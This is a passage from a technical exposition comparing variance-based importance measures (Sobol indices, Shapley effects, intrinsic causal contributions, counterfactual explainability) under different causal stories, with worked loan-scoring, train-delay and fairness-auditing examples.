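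Substitution doesn't change the output, so the shares, unlike product-of-marginals indices, divide the variance of real applicants' scores. The difference matters most for the lender who deducts points for schooling, whose score, Y = X2 − 0.5 X1, has a variance of 0.65. Under the first story, Y = 0.1 N1 + 0.8 N2. The table gives the shares for both models under all three stories.

| Story | Shares for Y = X2 | Shares for Y = X2 − 0.5 X1 |
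|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | X1 0.36, X2 0.64 | X1 0.02, X2 0.98 |
| X2 causes X1 | X1 0, X2 1 | X1 0.25, X2 0.75 |
| Z causes both | X1 0, X2 0.40, Z 0.60 | X1 0.15, X2 0.62, Z 0.23 |

None of these shares is negative, whereas schooling's covariance share and its intervention-based share in the common-cause story were both −0.08 for the second model.

But a small share can hide large effects that offset each other. In the first story, an extra unit of schooling raises the score by 0.6 through income and lowers it by 0.5 through the deduction. The share of 0.02 reflects only the net effect of 0.1, so an auditor should not use it to judge whether the lender penalises schooling.

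In the third story, Z is part of the model and has its own share. If the analyst leaves Z out because she can't observe it, the noise terms of schooling and income both contain Z, so they are no longer independent and the decomposition fails. Gao and Zhao suggest treating features that share a hidden cause as one large factor. Here that factor would contain both schooling and income and have a share of 1, which is correct but gives the analyst no information about either feature.

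For linear models there is a simple formula. After substitution, the coefficient of an input's noise is the total effect of that input on the output, summed over every causal path. The share of input j is therefore

(total effect of X_j on Y)² × (variance that X_j adds itself) / Var(Y)

Income has a total effect of 1 and an added variance of 0.64, and schooling has a total effect of 0.6 and an added variance of 1. The formula shows that noise-based shares count indirect effects in full, as a do-intervention does, but leave out the inherited part of an input's variance.

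### Intrinsic causal contributions

Once the equations contain products or other non-linear terms, noise terms can interact, and we need a rule for the interactions. Janzing and colleagues begin with a general measure of uncertainty. Let ψ(Y | N_T) be the uncertainty about Y that remains on average when one knows the noise terms in the set T. The intrinsic causal contribution (ICC) of X_j, given T, is the further reduction from learning N_j:

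ICC(X_j → Y | T) = ψ(Y | N_T) − ψ(Y | N_T, N_j)

With variance as the measure, ψ(Y | N_T) is E[Var(Y | N_T)]. Janzing and colleagues also derive an entropy version and note that contributions to other target quantities can be defined the same way. Entropy is awkward for a continuous score because it falls to minus infinity when the noise terms determine the score exactly, so there is no finite total to divide. Saha and colleagues choose variance because it is more intuitive and easier to estimate from limited data.

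Suppose the score is the product of schooling and income, Y = X1 X2, and schooling causes income as in the first story. Substitution gives

Y = 0.6 N1² + 0.8 N1 N2

with variance 0.72 + 0.64 = 1.36. If one learns N1 first, the best prediction of Y is 0.6 N1², which removes 0.72 of the variance, and learning N2 then removes the remaining 0.64. If one learns N2 first, the best prediction is 0.6 whatever its value, so N2 removes nothing and N1 then removes all 1.36. The contribution of each input depends on what one already knows.

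Janzing and colleagues deal with this by averaging over all orders, as in the Shapley value, which gives the Shapley form of ICC. Schooling receives ½ (0.72 + 1.36) = 1.04, or 76% of the variance, and income receives ½ (0 + 0.64) = 0.32, or 24%. The shares always sum to 1 if they include the output's own noise, like the delay that train C adds itself. A prediction from a trained network has no noise of its own, so the features' shares alone sum to 1.

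In the published 2024 version of their paper, Janzing and colleagues show that in the linear case the Shapley form reduces to simple analysis of variance on the noise terms. Learning a noise term in a linear model removes the same amount of variance regardless of which terms are already known, so averaging over orders does not change the result. The shares of 64%, 29% and 7% in the train example can therefore be calculated without the Shapley method.

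### Averaging only over causal orders

Saha and colleagues propose a second form, which averages only over the orders that place every cause before its effects. In the product example, the only such order is schooling and then income, which gives 53% to schooling and 47% to income. The restriction usually leaves fewer orders to evaluate, but its main advantage is that one can compute the result without knowing the noise terms.

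The reason is a lemma of Janzing and colleagues. Suppose T contains every cause of each of its members. The noise terms in T then determine the features in T, and they affect the output only through those features. Learning the noise terms therefore leaves the same uncertainty about the output as observing the features, or as setting them:

ψ(Y | N_T) = ψ(Y | X_T) = ψ(Y | do(X_T))

Every step in a causal order involves a set of this kind. In the first story, the method requires only the variance that remains after observing schooling (0.64) and after observing both features (0).

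The equality fails for a set that leaves out a cause. In the first story, knowing only income's noise leaves 0.36 of the variance, whereas knowing income itself leaves none. The Shapley form also averages over such sets and generally needs the equations themselves.

Janzing and colleagues consider the restricted version less satisfactory because it avoids the counterfactual information that the full construction uses. Saha and colleagues see this as an advantage, since analysts can rarely obtain that information, and they recommend the two versions for different purposes.

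Adding an arrow of zero strength to the graph can also make the shares in the restricted form jump, a weakness that Heskes and colleagues found in asymmetric Shapley values. The shares in the Shapley form stay the same, because such an arrow doesn't alter the output as a function of the noise terms. This is a strong reason to prefer the Shapley form when the equations are available.

Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, object to averaging over orders because an input's share measures something different in each order. In their example of hospital care, a patient's social group can affect her clinical condition, and both can affect which hospital she attends. If social group comes first, its share includes differences in care that arise because some groups are sicker. If clinical condition comes first, social group's share includes only differences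 between equally sick patients. The second share might suit a study of discrimination, even though that order places an effect before its cause.

When several causes are parallel, meaning that none affects another, Saarela and Karvanen prefer to combine them into one variable with a single share, which includes any interaction between them. This produces a unique order only if every member of an earlier group is a direct or indirect cause of every member of each later group. For example, if A causes B, B and C both cause Y, and C has no causal link to A or B, then no grouping of A, B and C satisfies the condition.

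### Interventions that preserve the structure

Noise terms cannot be observed or changed directly, so a critic could object that ICC describes abstract quantities rather than the effects of anything a person could do. Janzing and colleagues answer with structure-preserving interventions, which randomise each variable in a way that mimics its usual dependence on its parents and so leave the joint distribution of the observed variables unchanged.

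Suppose a dispatcher decides when train B leaves. She checks how late train A was, draws a random number from the distribution of B's added delay, and sends B off late by the sum of the two. Her rule leaves the joint distribution of the delays unchanged, whereas an ordinary do-intervention would ignore A's delay and so break the link between the trains. Because she drew the added delay herself, she knows its value and can work out that it accounts for 4 of the 14 units of variance in train C's delay.

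The dispatcher has measured train B's intrinsic contribution by changing only a departure time, which anyone can observe. On this argument, ICC is causal because conditioning on a noise term gives the same answer as randomising the variable itself in this way. The argument also explains why an exact copy of a parent is assigned zero contribution. Once the parent's value is set, the copy's value is fixed, so a structure-preserving intervention cannot change it.

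This meets the objection only if the experimenter knows which equation to imitate. Suppose W1 and N are independent fair coins that equal +1 or −1, and the output is Y = W2. The equations W2 = N and W2 = W1 N produce the same joint distribution of W1 and W2, so she could randomise W2 by either one. W1 receives a share of 0 under the first equation, but the Shapley form gives it one half under the second. The experiment therefore measures the contribution under the equation she chose, which may not be the one that actually generates W2.

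The example also shows that a property Saha and colleagues prove for ICC does not hold for every choice of equations. The property is that a feature receives a share of zero if setting it never changes the distribution of the output, whichever other features one also sets. Setting W1 never changes the distribution of W2, yet the Shapley share of W1 is one half under W2 = W1 N. The property holds in their framework because they represent every system with equations that increase in the variable's own noise. This excludes W2 = W1 N, since W1 N decreases in N when W1 is −1. The causal-order form gives W1 a share of 0 under either equation.

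### A hypothetical twin

Gao and Zhao reach noise terms by a different route, from studies of twins. Suppose a trait such as height depends on a person's genes G and environment E, which are causally independent. Now imagine a twin with a fresh draw of genes, G′, and exactly the same environment. The importance of genes is

ξ = Var( Y(G, E) − Y(G′, E) ) / (2 Var(Y)) = 1 − Cor( Y(G, E), Y(G′, E) )

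If genes make no difference, the twins always have the same height and ξ is 0. If only genes matter, the twins differ as much as two strangers do and ξ is 1. The formula is Jansen's squared-difference formula for the total index, with genes as the redrawn input.

For dependent features, Gao and Zhao redraw a feature's noise term and recompute everything that depends on it. In the first story, the applicant whose schooling, income and score are all 1 has N2 = 0.5. Another applicant with the same N2 but schooling of −1 has an income of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, and her score is also −0.2. Averaging half the squared difference in score over all such pairs gives 0.36 for schooling. Pairs with the same schooling but different values of N2 give 0.64 for income.

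In general, write the output as a function f of all the noise terms, N. The counterfactual explainability of a set of variables S is

ξ(S) = Var( f(N) − f(N′_S, N_−S) ) / (2 Var(Y))

where N′ is an independent copy of N. It is the total index of S, computed on noise terms.

Gao and Zhao define a variable's noise term through its potential outcomes. The incomes the applicant would have at every possible level of schooling form the line 0.6 x + 0.4. Redrawing income's noise means replacing her whole line with another applicant's. The measure is counterfactual because it depends on the whole line, although we observe only one point on each applicant's line.

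The outcome also has its own potential outcomes. The lender's score has no noise, so its explainability by its own noise is 0. Whether an applicant repays a loan also depends on things outside the model, so the explainability of repayment by its own noise is whatever the features leave unexplained.

### One probability measure for all the shares

Gao and Zhao show that, for independent inputs, first-order, closed and total indices are probabilities of different statements under a single distribution. Sensitivity analysts have long treated these indices as separate measures of importance.

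The Sobol indices S_T are non-negative and sum to 1, so we can use them as the probabilities of drawing each set T. An input explains some of the output whenever the drawn set contains it. The probability that T contains input 1 is the sum of all the indices that involve input 1, which is its total index. The probability that T contains only inputs from A is the closed index of A.

Gao and Zhao call the collection of all such statements, built with "and", "or" and "not", the explanation algebra. In the product example, the probability is 0.53 for the set containing only schooling's noise, 0 for the set containing only income's noise, and 0.47 for the set containing both. The statements then have these probabilities:

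| Statement | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | Schooling explains it, alone or jointly | 1 |
| X2 | Income explains it, alone or jointly | 0.47 |
| X1 and X2 | Their interaction explains it | 0.47 |
| X1 and not X2 | Schooling alone explains it | 0.53 |
| X2 and not X1 | Income alone explains it | 0 |
| X1 or X2 | At least one of them explains it | 1 |

Gao and Zhao prove that any one of four families of numbers determines the same distribution: the Sobol indices, the closed indices, the total indices or the interaction probabilities. Each family has one number for every set of inputs. For example, the total indices give the interaction as 1 + 0.47 − 1 = 0.47, by the usual rule for the probability that two events both happen.

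One can also compute an interaction directly by redrawing the two noise terms separately and together:

I = f(n1′, n2′) − f(n1′, n2) − f(n1, n2′) + f(n1, n2)

This contrast is zero whenever f is a sum of one function of n1 and another of n2. Its variance divided by 4 Var(Y) is the interaction probability. For the product of two coins, I = (w1′ − w1)(w2′ − w2), which has variance 4, and Var(Y) = 1, so the interaction accounts for all of the variance of Y.

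Some facts about Sobol indices are easy to see in this form. The total indices sum to at least 1, because adding the separate probabilities counts any overlap more than once. If two inputs have an interaction probability of zero, so does every larger set containing both. A Venn diagram can show the whole distribution for two or three inputs.

The construction needs independent terms because covariance shares for dependent inputs can be negative, so they cannot serve as probabilities. Replacing the inputs with their noise terms makes the indices non-negative again.

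### The axioms behind the total index

Gao and Zhao also give axioms that lead to the total index. They state the axioms for independent inputs, and the result carries over to noise terms. The explained amount of an output is a number that depends on the output and on which inputs are used to explain it.

Several of the axioms determine the total amount that the inputs explain together. This amount must be non-negative, depend only on the output's distribution, and change continuously with it. The order of the inputs must not matter. If the output is the sum of two independent inputs, its amount must equal the sum of the amounts for the two inputs. A 1999 theorem by Lutz Mattner shows that only the variance, up to a constant factor, has these properties.

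Another axiom, which Gao and Zhao call linearity, concerns groups of inputs. When input 1 is fixed at a value w1, the other inputs explain some amount of the remaining variation. The average of this amount over all values of w1 must equal the amount they explain in the original model. With input 1 fixed, the other inputs explain all the remaining variance, Var(Y | W1 = w1). Its average is E[Var(Y | W1)], which is the total index of the other inputs before dividing by Var(Y). Repeating this step gives the total index of any group.

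A final axiom requires the amounts for mutually exclusive statements to add up. Together with the others, it determines the whole distribution on the explanation algebra.

Linearity is the main axiom that rules out other indices, and a supporter of one of those indices has good grounds to reject it. For the product of two coins, linearity assigns W1 a value of 1, so its closed index of 0 and its Shapley effect of one half both violate the axiom. But someone who will learn W1 and never W2 has no reason to average over cases in which W2 is fixed, and for her the closed index of 0 is the right answer. The axiom is more natural for studying a mechanism, where one asks what a change in W1 does while everything else stays fixed.

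The axiom about sums excludes entropy because the entropy of a sum is generally not the sum of the entropies. Analysts who prefer entropy can still use ICC, which lets them choose the uncertainty measure. Gao and Zhao describe ICC as the more general notion.

### Shares that sum to 1 and totals that overlap

With variance as the measure, the two proposals use the same noise terms and differ only in how they treat interactions. A linear model has no interactions, so both give schooling 0.36 and income 0.64 in the first story. They give different values when the model is the product of schooling and income.

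| Measure | Schooling | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, Shapley form | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |
| ICC, causal-order form | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Counterfactual explainability | 1 | 0.47 | 1.47 |

The Shapley form splits the interaction of 0.47 equally between the two features. The causal-order form gives all of it to income, which comes later in the causal order. Counterfactual explainability counts it for both features and also reports it separately. A railway company that must divide a fixed compensation bill among operators needs shares that sum to 1. But splitting the second term of 0.6 N1² + 0.8 N1 N2 equally is a convention about fairness that does not follow from the equation, and a researcher who wants to understand the mechanism loses information by applying it.

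Suppose a policy gave every applicant the same value of N2, chosen at random from its distribution. The variance of the scores would then be 0.72 + 0.64 N2². This averages 1.36, the same as before, so the policy would not reduce the variance on average, even though income's share in the table is 0.24, 0.47 or 0.47. This result can be predicted from the probability that income alone explains the output, which is 0. An analyst can read that probability from the explanation algebra but cannot recover it from a list of Shapley shares.

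## When the two kinds of measure agree

Classical Sobol indices require only a function and a distribution for its inputs. Noise-based indices also require structural equations, which are much harder to obtain. The two usually agree when the inputs are independent, but no test of statistical independence can guarantee that they will, so an analyst who finds no dependence in her data still can't safely ignore the causal graph. When the inputs are dependent, some of the indices still agree, and the causal graph determines which ones.

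### A theorem for independent features

Saha and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the intrinsic causal contribution (ICC) to Sobol indices. Suppose the features are independent, Y is a network's prediction, and variance measures uncertainty. Then for every set of features A,

Var(E[Y | N_A]) / Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_A]) / Var(Y) = Σ S_T, summed over all T contained in A

and the Shapley form of ICC is

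ICC of X_j = Σ S_T / |T|, summed over all T that contain j

The first line means that learning the noise terms of A removes the same share of variance as learning the features themselves. This share is the closed index of A. The second line means that the Shapley form of ICC equals the ordinary Shapley effect.

To prove this, we list the features in any set A first, then the remaining features. If the list is a causal order, with every cause before its effects, then A contains all the causes of its members. The lemma of Janzing and colleagues then implies that the noise terms of A are as informative about the output as the features in A. Saha and colleagues argue that when the features are independent, every order is a causal order, so the lemma covers every set. The rest of the proof uses two classical results, that the closed index is a sum of Sobol indices and that averaging over orders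 splits each interaction equally among its members.

Jansen's model, Y = e^U e^V, is a simple case. If neither U nor V causes the other, their ICC shares are 0.4375 and 0.5625, the same as their Shapley effects.

Gao and Zhao show that counterfactual explainability reduces to the classical total index in a similar way, giving 0.625 for U and 0.75 for V. But they state the result for causally independent inputs, meaning inputs that are statistically independent and have no effect on each other. When an input has no causes, redrawing its noise term is the same as redrawing the input. The theorem of Saha and colleagues assumes only statistical independence, which is not enough.

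### Independent coins with a causal link

An example from Gao and Zhao shows the problem. Let W1 and N2 be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let

W2 = W1 N2 and Y = W1 W2

W1 affects W2, but the two are statistically independent. As a function of W1 and W2, the output is a pure interaction, so each input has a first-order index of 0, a total index of 1 and a Shapley effect of one half.

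Substituting the equation for W2 gives Y = W1 × W1 N2 = N2, because W1² is always 1. The noise-based shares are therefore 0 for W1 and 1 for W2, under both forms of ICC and under counterfactual explainability. If W1 changes sign and N2 does not, W2 changes sign too, and the two changes cancel in the product. An auditor who changed W1 while holding W2 fixed would reverse the output's sign every time and would reasonably conclude that the formula uses W1.

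Gao and Zhao compare three causal models for the same formula, Y = W1 W2. The table gives the total share of each input and the share of their interaction.

| Causal relation | Equations | W1 | W2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither causes the other | W1 = N1, W2 = N2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W1 causes W2 | W1 = N1, W2 = W1 N2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W2 causes W1 | W2 = N2, W1 = W2 N1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three models produce the same distribution of W1, W2 and Y, and the classical indices match only the first row.

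The proof fails at the claim that independence makes every order causal. In the second model, listing W2 before W1 puts an effect before its cause, so the lemma does not cover the set containing only W2. N2 determines the output exactly, but W2 alone does not help predict it, so the two closed indices that the theorem equates are 1 for N2 and 0 for W2.

Gao and Zhao also show that the classical answer depends on which independent inputs the analyst lists. They use three coins, W1, W2 and N2, whose product is always 1 and any two of which are independent. One analyst lists W1 and W2 as the inputs and writes the output as W1 W2. Another lists W1 and N2 and writes it as N2. Both have independent inputs and a formula that is always correct, yet the total index of W1 is 1 for the first analyst and 0 for the second. Gao and Zhao prefer to treat the two formulas as different causal models, so they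 require a causal graph. One could instead accept that an input's importance depends on which other inputs are listed.

### Two conditions that restore the agreement

The theorem holds whenever the features are causally independent. Each feature is then a function of its own noise term alone, X_j = f_j(N_j), and the output depends on that noise term only through the feature. The noise terms of any set A therefore explain as much of the output as the features in A, for any functions f_j.

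The other condition, which Saha and colleagues build into their framework, is that each feature increases with its own noise term when its causes are held fixed. To see why this helps, suppose X2 = f(X1, N2) increases with N2, and X2 is statistically independent of X1. Then f(x1, N2) has the same distribution for every value x1. If the variables are continuous, an increasing function must map each percentile of N2 to the same percentile of X2. Only one function does this, so f must be the same function of N2 for every x1, and X1 drops out of the equation.

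When the equations are increasing, jointly independent features are also causally independent, and the theorem is correct. The equation W2 = W1 N2 violates this condition.

The problem arises with normal variables as well as coins. Let W1 and N2 be independent standard normal variables. Let W2 equal N2 when W1 is positive and −N2 when W1 is negative, and let Y equal W2 when W1 is positive and −W2 when W1 is negative. Then W1 and W2 are again independent, Y equals N2, and all the indices are the same as before.

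Suppose half the students taking an exam do better on essays and half on multiple-choice questions, and the gains and losses balance so that the distribution of marks is the same in both formats. If the school assigns formats at random, the format is statistically independent of the mark, but it affects every student's mark. An increasing equation would rule this out, because students would have to keep their ranks when the format changes.

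Saha and colleagues learn the equations with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns independent noise into imitation data through increasing functions. If the network perfectly fitted data from the normal version of the example, its equations would make W1 and W2 causally independent, and the Shapley form would give each a share of one half. The theorem would hold for the learned equations, but the shares would be wrong for the mechanism that produced the data.

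Saha and colleagues conclude that the two forms of ICC coincide for independent features, which is true if the graph has no arrows between the features. But even an arrow of zero strength from W1 to W2 can make the causal-order form differ from the Sobol formula. For the output W1 W2, the causal-order form attributes all of the variance to W2, instead of half. Such an arrow makes no difference if the model has no interactions, because every order then gives the same contributions.

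The two forms can also differ on real data, where the features are dependent. Saha and colleagues found similar values for the two forms in a model of cars' fuel consumption, but in a model trained on criminal records, the causal-order form ranked recidivism first and the Shapley form ranked it second.

### Sets that contain their own causes

The lemma behind the theorem applies to dependent features, although the theorem itself does not. If a set of features contains all the causes of its members, its closed index is the same whether one observes the features, sets them to values drawn from their usual joint distribution, or learns their noise terms.

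A feature without causes is the simplest such set, so its first-order index is causal. In the first story of the running example, where schooling causes income, schooling's index is 0.36. This is the share of variance explained whether we measure it by observing schooling, by setting it, or from its noise term.

For both features and noise terms, the closed index of a set and the total index of the remaining inputs sum to 1. The two total indices therefore also agree for any set that contains every input its members affect, because the inputs outside the set then include all their own causes. In the first story, income is such a set, and its total index is 0.64 under both definitions.

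The noise-based shares therefore equal two of the ordinary indices, the closed index of schooling (0.36) and the total index of income (0.64). If income causes schooling instead, the shares are the closed index of income (1) and the total index of schooling (0). An analyst who knows which input causes the other can get both shares from the ordinary indices without fitting structural equations.

The other indices do not agree in general. Suppose schooling causes income and the score is their product, Y = X1 X2.

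| Index | Computed from the features | Computed from the noise terms |
|---|---|---|
| Closed index of schooling | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Total index of schooling | 0.47 | 1 |
| Closed index of income | 0.53 | 0 |
| Total index of income | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The closed index of income is 0.53 when computed from the features, because we can also learn about someone's schooling from her income, but not from income's own noise.

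The gap is also large in the train example. Observing train B's delay explains 13/14 of the variance in train C's delay, while B's noise term explains only 4/14. The set containing only B leaves out a cause, train A, which accounts for the difference of 9/14.

A feature must also share no hidden cause with the other inputs or the output. In the third story, where wealthy parents (Z) provide both schooling and income, schooling's index of 0.36 is not causal. If the analyst includes Z as an input, Z is the feature without causes, and its first-order index of 0.60 is causal.

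Sets that contain their own causes have another advantage. Gao and Zhao prove that the counterfactual explainability of such a set stays the same when the analyst adds variables to the graph, provided that the set still contains all its causes. Adding occupation between schooling and income, for example, would not change schooling's share. If the added variable is a cause of schooling, the old share belongs to schooling and that variable together.

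Gao and Zhao checked this with American income data and three causal graphs that included different variables. Sex had no causes in any of the graphs, so its explainability should be the same in all three. The estimates were broadly consistent, while the Shapley value of sex varied more across graphs.

### Making dependent inputs independent, one at a time

Sensitivity analysts have their own way of replacing dependent inputs with independent ones, which does not mention causes. In 2012, Mara and Tarantola based a set of indices on a transformation that Rosenblatt had published in 1952. The analyst puts the inputs in some order. She replaces the first input with its percentile, the second with its percentile among cases that have the same value of the first, the third with its percentile among cases that match on the first two, and so on:

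U1 = F(X1), U2 = F(X2 | X1), U3 = F(X3 | X1, X2), …

where F is the cumulative distribution function. For continuous inputs, these percentiles are independent and uniformly distributed. Running the transformation backwards expresses the output as a function of the percentiles, and the ordinary Sobol indices of that function divide the observed variance.

The idea is easier to see with normal inputs. If schooling comes first, the running example becomes

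X2 = 0.6 X1 + 0.8 Z2

where Z2 is a standard normal variable independent of X1. Lamboni (2026), in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, calls an equation of this kind a dependency model and Z2 an innovation variable, because it contains the information about X2 that remains once X1 is known. The score is then Y = 0.6 X1 + 0.8 Z2, with indices of 0.36 for schooling and 0.64 for income. If income comes first, the score is simply X2, and the indices are 0 and 1.

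These equal the noise-based shares in the first two stories, and the dependency models have the same form as the structural equations. Both dependency models correctly describe the same distribution, whichever story is true. But a structural equation also describes what would happen if someone changed schooling, and at most one of the two models can describe that correctly.

The innovation variables match the noise terms under two conditions. First, the order must put every cause before its effects, with no hidden common causes. Second, each variable must increase with its own noise term when its causes are fixed, a condition Gao and Zhao call comonotonicity of the potential outcomes.

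Under the first condition, once the causes of X_j are known, the other inputs that come before it provide no more information about it. The transformation therefore gives the percentile of X_j among cases with the same values of those causes. Under the second, X_j increases with its noise N_j within that group, so the percentile of X_j is also the percentile of N_j. For continuous variables, this percentile and N_j carry the same information, so every Sobol index computed from the percentiles equals the corresponding noise-based index.

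Gao and Zhao use the same construction to estimate their measure. They draw independent uniform numbers and convert them into values of the variables, one variable at a time in causal order, using the conditional quantile function of each variable given its causes. This is the inverse Rosenblatt transformation. Every order consistent with the causal graph gives the same indices.

An order that violates an arrow can give very different indices. If the railway puts train B before train A, B's index is 13/14 and A's is 0, although A's own faults cause 9/14 of the variance in C's delay. The results show no sign of the error, because for any order the indices are never negative and, with the interactions included, sum to 1.

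In the common-cause story, neither order of schooling and income is right. The analyst must include Z and put it first, which reproduces the noise-based shares.

Even the right order fails if the second condition does not hold. In the normal version of the coin example, W1 and W2 are already independent, so the transformation changes only their scales. The total indices are therefore both 1, while the noise-based shares are 0 and 1.

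### Averaging over all orders

When the causal order is unknown, Lamboni averages first-order and total indices, computed from dependency models, over all possible orders and calls the results dependent sensitivity indices. When the inputs are independent, these are the ordinary Sobol indices. With dependent inputs, an input's Shapley effect can lie outside the range between its ordinary closed and total indices, but Lamboni proves that it always lies between the two averaged indices. For a linear model with normal inputs and no exact linear relations among them, the Shapley effect and both averaged indices are equal. In the running example, all three are 0.18 for schooling and 0.82 for income.

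For the product Y = X1 X2, each input has an averaged first-order index of 0.26, a Shapley effect of 0.50 and an averaged total index of 0.74. If schooling causes income, the noise-based total indices are 1 for schooling and 0.47 for income. If income causes schooling, the two values are swapped, so averaging over both orders gives each input 0.74. The average therefore combines the indices from the correct causal model with those from an incorrect one.

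The averaged indices are still useful for approximating Shapley effects. An input's dependency-model index depends on which inputs come before it but not on their order, so the analyst doesn't need to try every order. With ten mutually dependent inputs, Lamboni's method can work with as few as 1,260 of the 3,628,800 possible orders. Lamboni also derives upper bounds on the total indices from the model's slopes. If an input's bound is close to zero, its Shapley effect must be too, and the analyst can set the input aside without calculating the effect.

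### Four indices for auditing fairness

Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, apply the ordered indices of Mara and Tarantola to the question of whether a model discriminates. They place the feature under study first in the order and then last, and compute its first-order and total indices in each position. This gives four indices for every feature. In the running example, where Y = X2, they are:

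| Position of the feature | Index | Schooling | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First-order (the usual closed index) | 0.36 | 1 |
| First | Total | 0.36 | 1 |
| Last | First-order | 0 | 0.64 |
| Last | Total (the usual total index) | 0 | 0.64 |

The indices in first position include what the feature shares with the others, and those in last position leave out that shared part. In either position, the gap between the first-order and total indices comes from interactions, and there are none here. Bénesse and colleagues use an almost identical example and describe the influence of X1 as "bouncing" off X2 to reach the output.

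They then match these indices to definitions of fairness. Statistical parity requires predictions to be independent of a sensitive feature such as sex. For a yes-or-no decision, this is equivalent to a closed index of zero. For a continuous score, a closed index of zero guarantees only that the groups have equal averages. Another definition requires people who differ only in the sensitive feature to receive the same prediction, which corresponds to a total index of zero.

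A model can satisfy one definition and violate the other. Bénesse and colleagues give the example of a college where men and women apply to different departments, some more competitive than others. If the admissions decision depends only on the department and a test score, the total index of gender is zero, but gender can still have a positive closed index.

Checking one sensitive feature at a time can also miss discrimination based on a combination of them. If the output is the product of two independent sensitive features, each coded as +1 or −1 with equal probability, each has a closed index of 0, but the pair has a closed index of 1.

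Bénesse and colleagues also propose reading causal structure from the indices. A total index of zero in first position is supposed to show that no causal path leads from the sensitive feature to the output, and a total index of zero in last position is supposed to show that no direct arrow connects them. They acknowledge that the indices rest on correlations, but argue that this does not matter for fairness because sensitive features usually have no causes in the graph.

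This is a good defence for the closed index. If sex has no causes in the graph and shares no hidden cause with the other variables, the set containing only sex contains all its own causes, so its closed index is causal. The total index in first position also depends on the innovation variables of the other features, so it is generally causal only if those features are also in a causal order and increase with their own noise terms.

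Even then, the first rule can fail when effects cancel. Suppose schooling causes income and the lender deducts 0.6 points for each unit of schooling, so that

Y = X2 − 0.6 X1 = 0.8 N2

Both of schooling's indices in first position are zero, although schooling affects the score directly through the deduction and indirectly through income. The indices are zero because the two effects cancel, and an auditor who took this to mean that there were no paths would miss the deduction. In last position, schooling has an index of 0.36, which reveals the deduction. The example also contradicts a claim by Bénesse and colleagues that an index in last position never exceeds the corresponding first-position index.

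The second rule is safer, but it fails if the other features determine the sensitive one exactly. For example, if a lender's file contains two copies of the same field and the program reads only one, both copies have a total index of zero, even the one it reads.

Bénesse and colleagues interpret the gap between a feature's indices in first and last position as a measure of the influence that passes through other features. In one of their simulations, the output is 0.7 X + 0.3 S, where X and the sensitive feature S have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5. The index of S is 0.535 in first position and 0.085 in last position, a gap of 0.45. If S causes X, the indirect path through X has an effect of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the direct path has an effect of 0.3. Alone, the indirect path would account for 0.16 of the output's variance and the direct path for 0.11. Another 0.27 arises because the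 two effects reinforce each other, and the gap includes all of it. The gap is therefore almost three times the share that the indirect path would have alone.

For real data, Bénesse and colleagues use Cramér–von Mises indices. These measure how much a feature helps predict whether the output falls below a threshold, averaged over thresholds, so they reflect the output's whole distribution and not only its variance. In a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, age had the largest gap between its two indices, and much of the influence of sex also came through other features. Bénesse and colleagues conclude that deleting sex from the data would not make the predictions fair. Age and sex plausibly have no causes among the inputs, so a causal reading of their first-position indices is at least defensible. The same reading would be hard to defend for occupation or marital status,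 because age and sex can affect both.

They also studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Every index in last position was zero, which they take to mean that the tool does not rely on any single variable. But the index would also be zero for a variable the tool relies on heavily if the other variables in the data could reproduce its contribution. When they instead analysed the tool's errors, by comparing its predictions with actual reoffending over two years, they found that race was influential.

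## When they disagree, and over what

In the running example, the score equals income (Y = X2), and schooling and income have a correlation of 0.6. Each cell of the table gives a measure's values for this example, with schooling first and income second.

| Measure | Schooling causes income | Income causes schooling | Wealthy parents (Z) cause both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed index | 0.36, 1 | 0.36, 1 | 0.36, 1 |
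| Total index | 0, 0.64 | 0, 0.64 | 0, 0.64 |
| Shapley effect | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Product-of-marginals index | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| do-based Shapley share | 0.18, 0.82 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Noise-based share | 0.36, 0.64 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.40 (and Z 0.60) |

The top row means that learning an applicant's schooling removes 36% of the variance in her score on average, and learning her income removes all of it. An input's total index is the average share of the variance that remains when only the other input is known, which is 0 for schooling and 64% for income. The Shapley effects are the averages of these two rows. The next two rows give schooling 0 because the lender's formula doesn't use it.

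The first five rows are the same in every column because they depend only on the formula and the joint distribution. The last two also depend on what causes what. Setting someone's schooling affects her score only if schooling causes income, so schooling's do-based share is 0.18 in the first column and 0 in the others. The noise-based row gives the share of variance that originated in each variable. If schooling causes income, 36% of the variance in scores originated in schooling. If wealthy parents provide both, 60% originated with the parents, 40% in income itself, and none in schooling.

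The same number in the table can mean different things. Schooling's closed index is 0.36 in both the first and last columns, but it matches schooling's noise-based share in the first and reflects only an association through the parents in the last. This is why Saha and colleagues complain that classical indices do not distinguish causal associations from confounded ones. The middle column is a poor test case because four of the seven measures give 0 and 1 there.

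### Credit for an input the function does not use

Schooling receives credit in some rows, for one of two unrelated reasons. The closed index and the Shapley effect credit it for the information it carries about income. Critics of the Shapley effect call this kind of credit "Shapley's joke". The do-based and noise-based measures credit schooling for its effect on income, if it has one. If income causes schooling, only the first reason applies.

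Whether schooling matters therefore depends on how we define irrelevance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, and the running example separates most of them.

| Sense | A feature is irrelevant if | Is schooling irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing it alone never changes the function's value | Yes |
| Marginal | It is statistically independent of the outcome | No |
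| Conditional | It is independent of the outcome once all other features are known | Yes |
| Risk-based | The best predictor of a chosen type does equally well without it | Yes |
| Causal | Setting it never changes the outcome's distribution | Only if it does not cause income |

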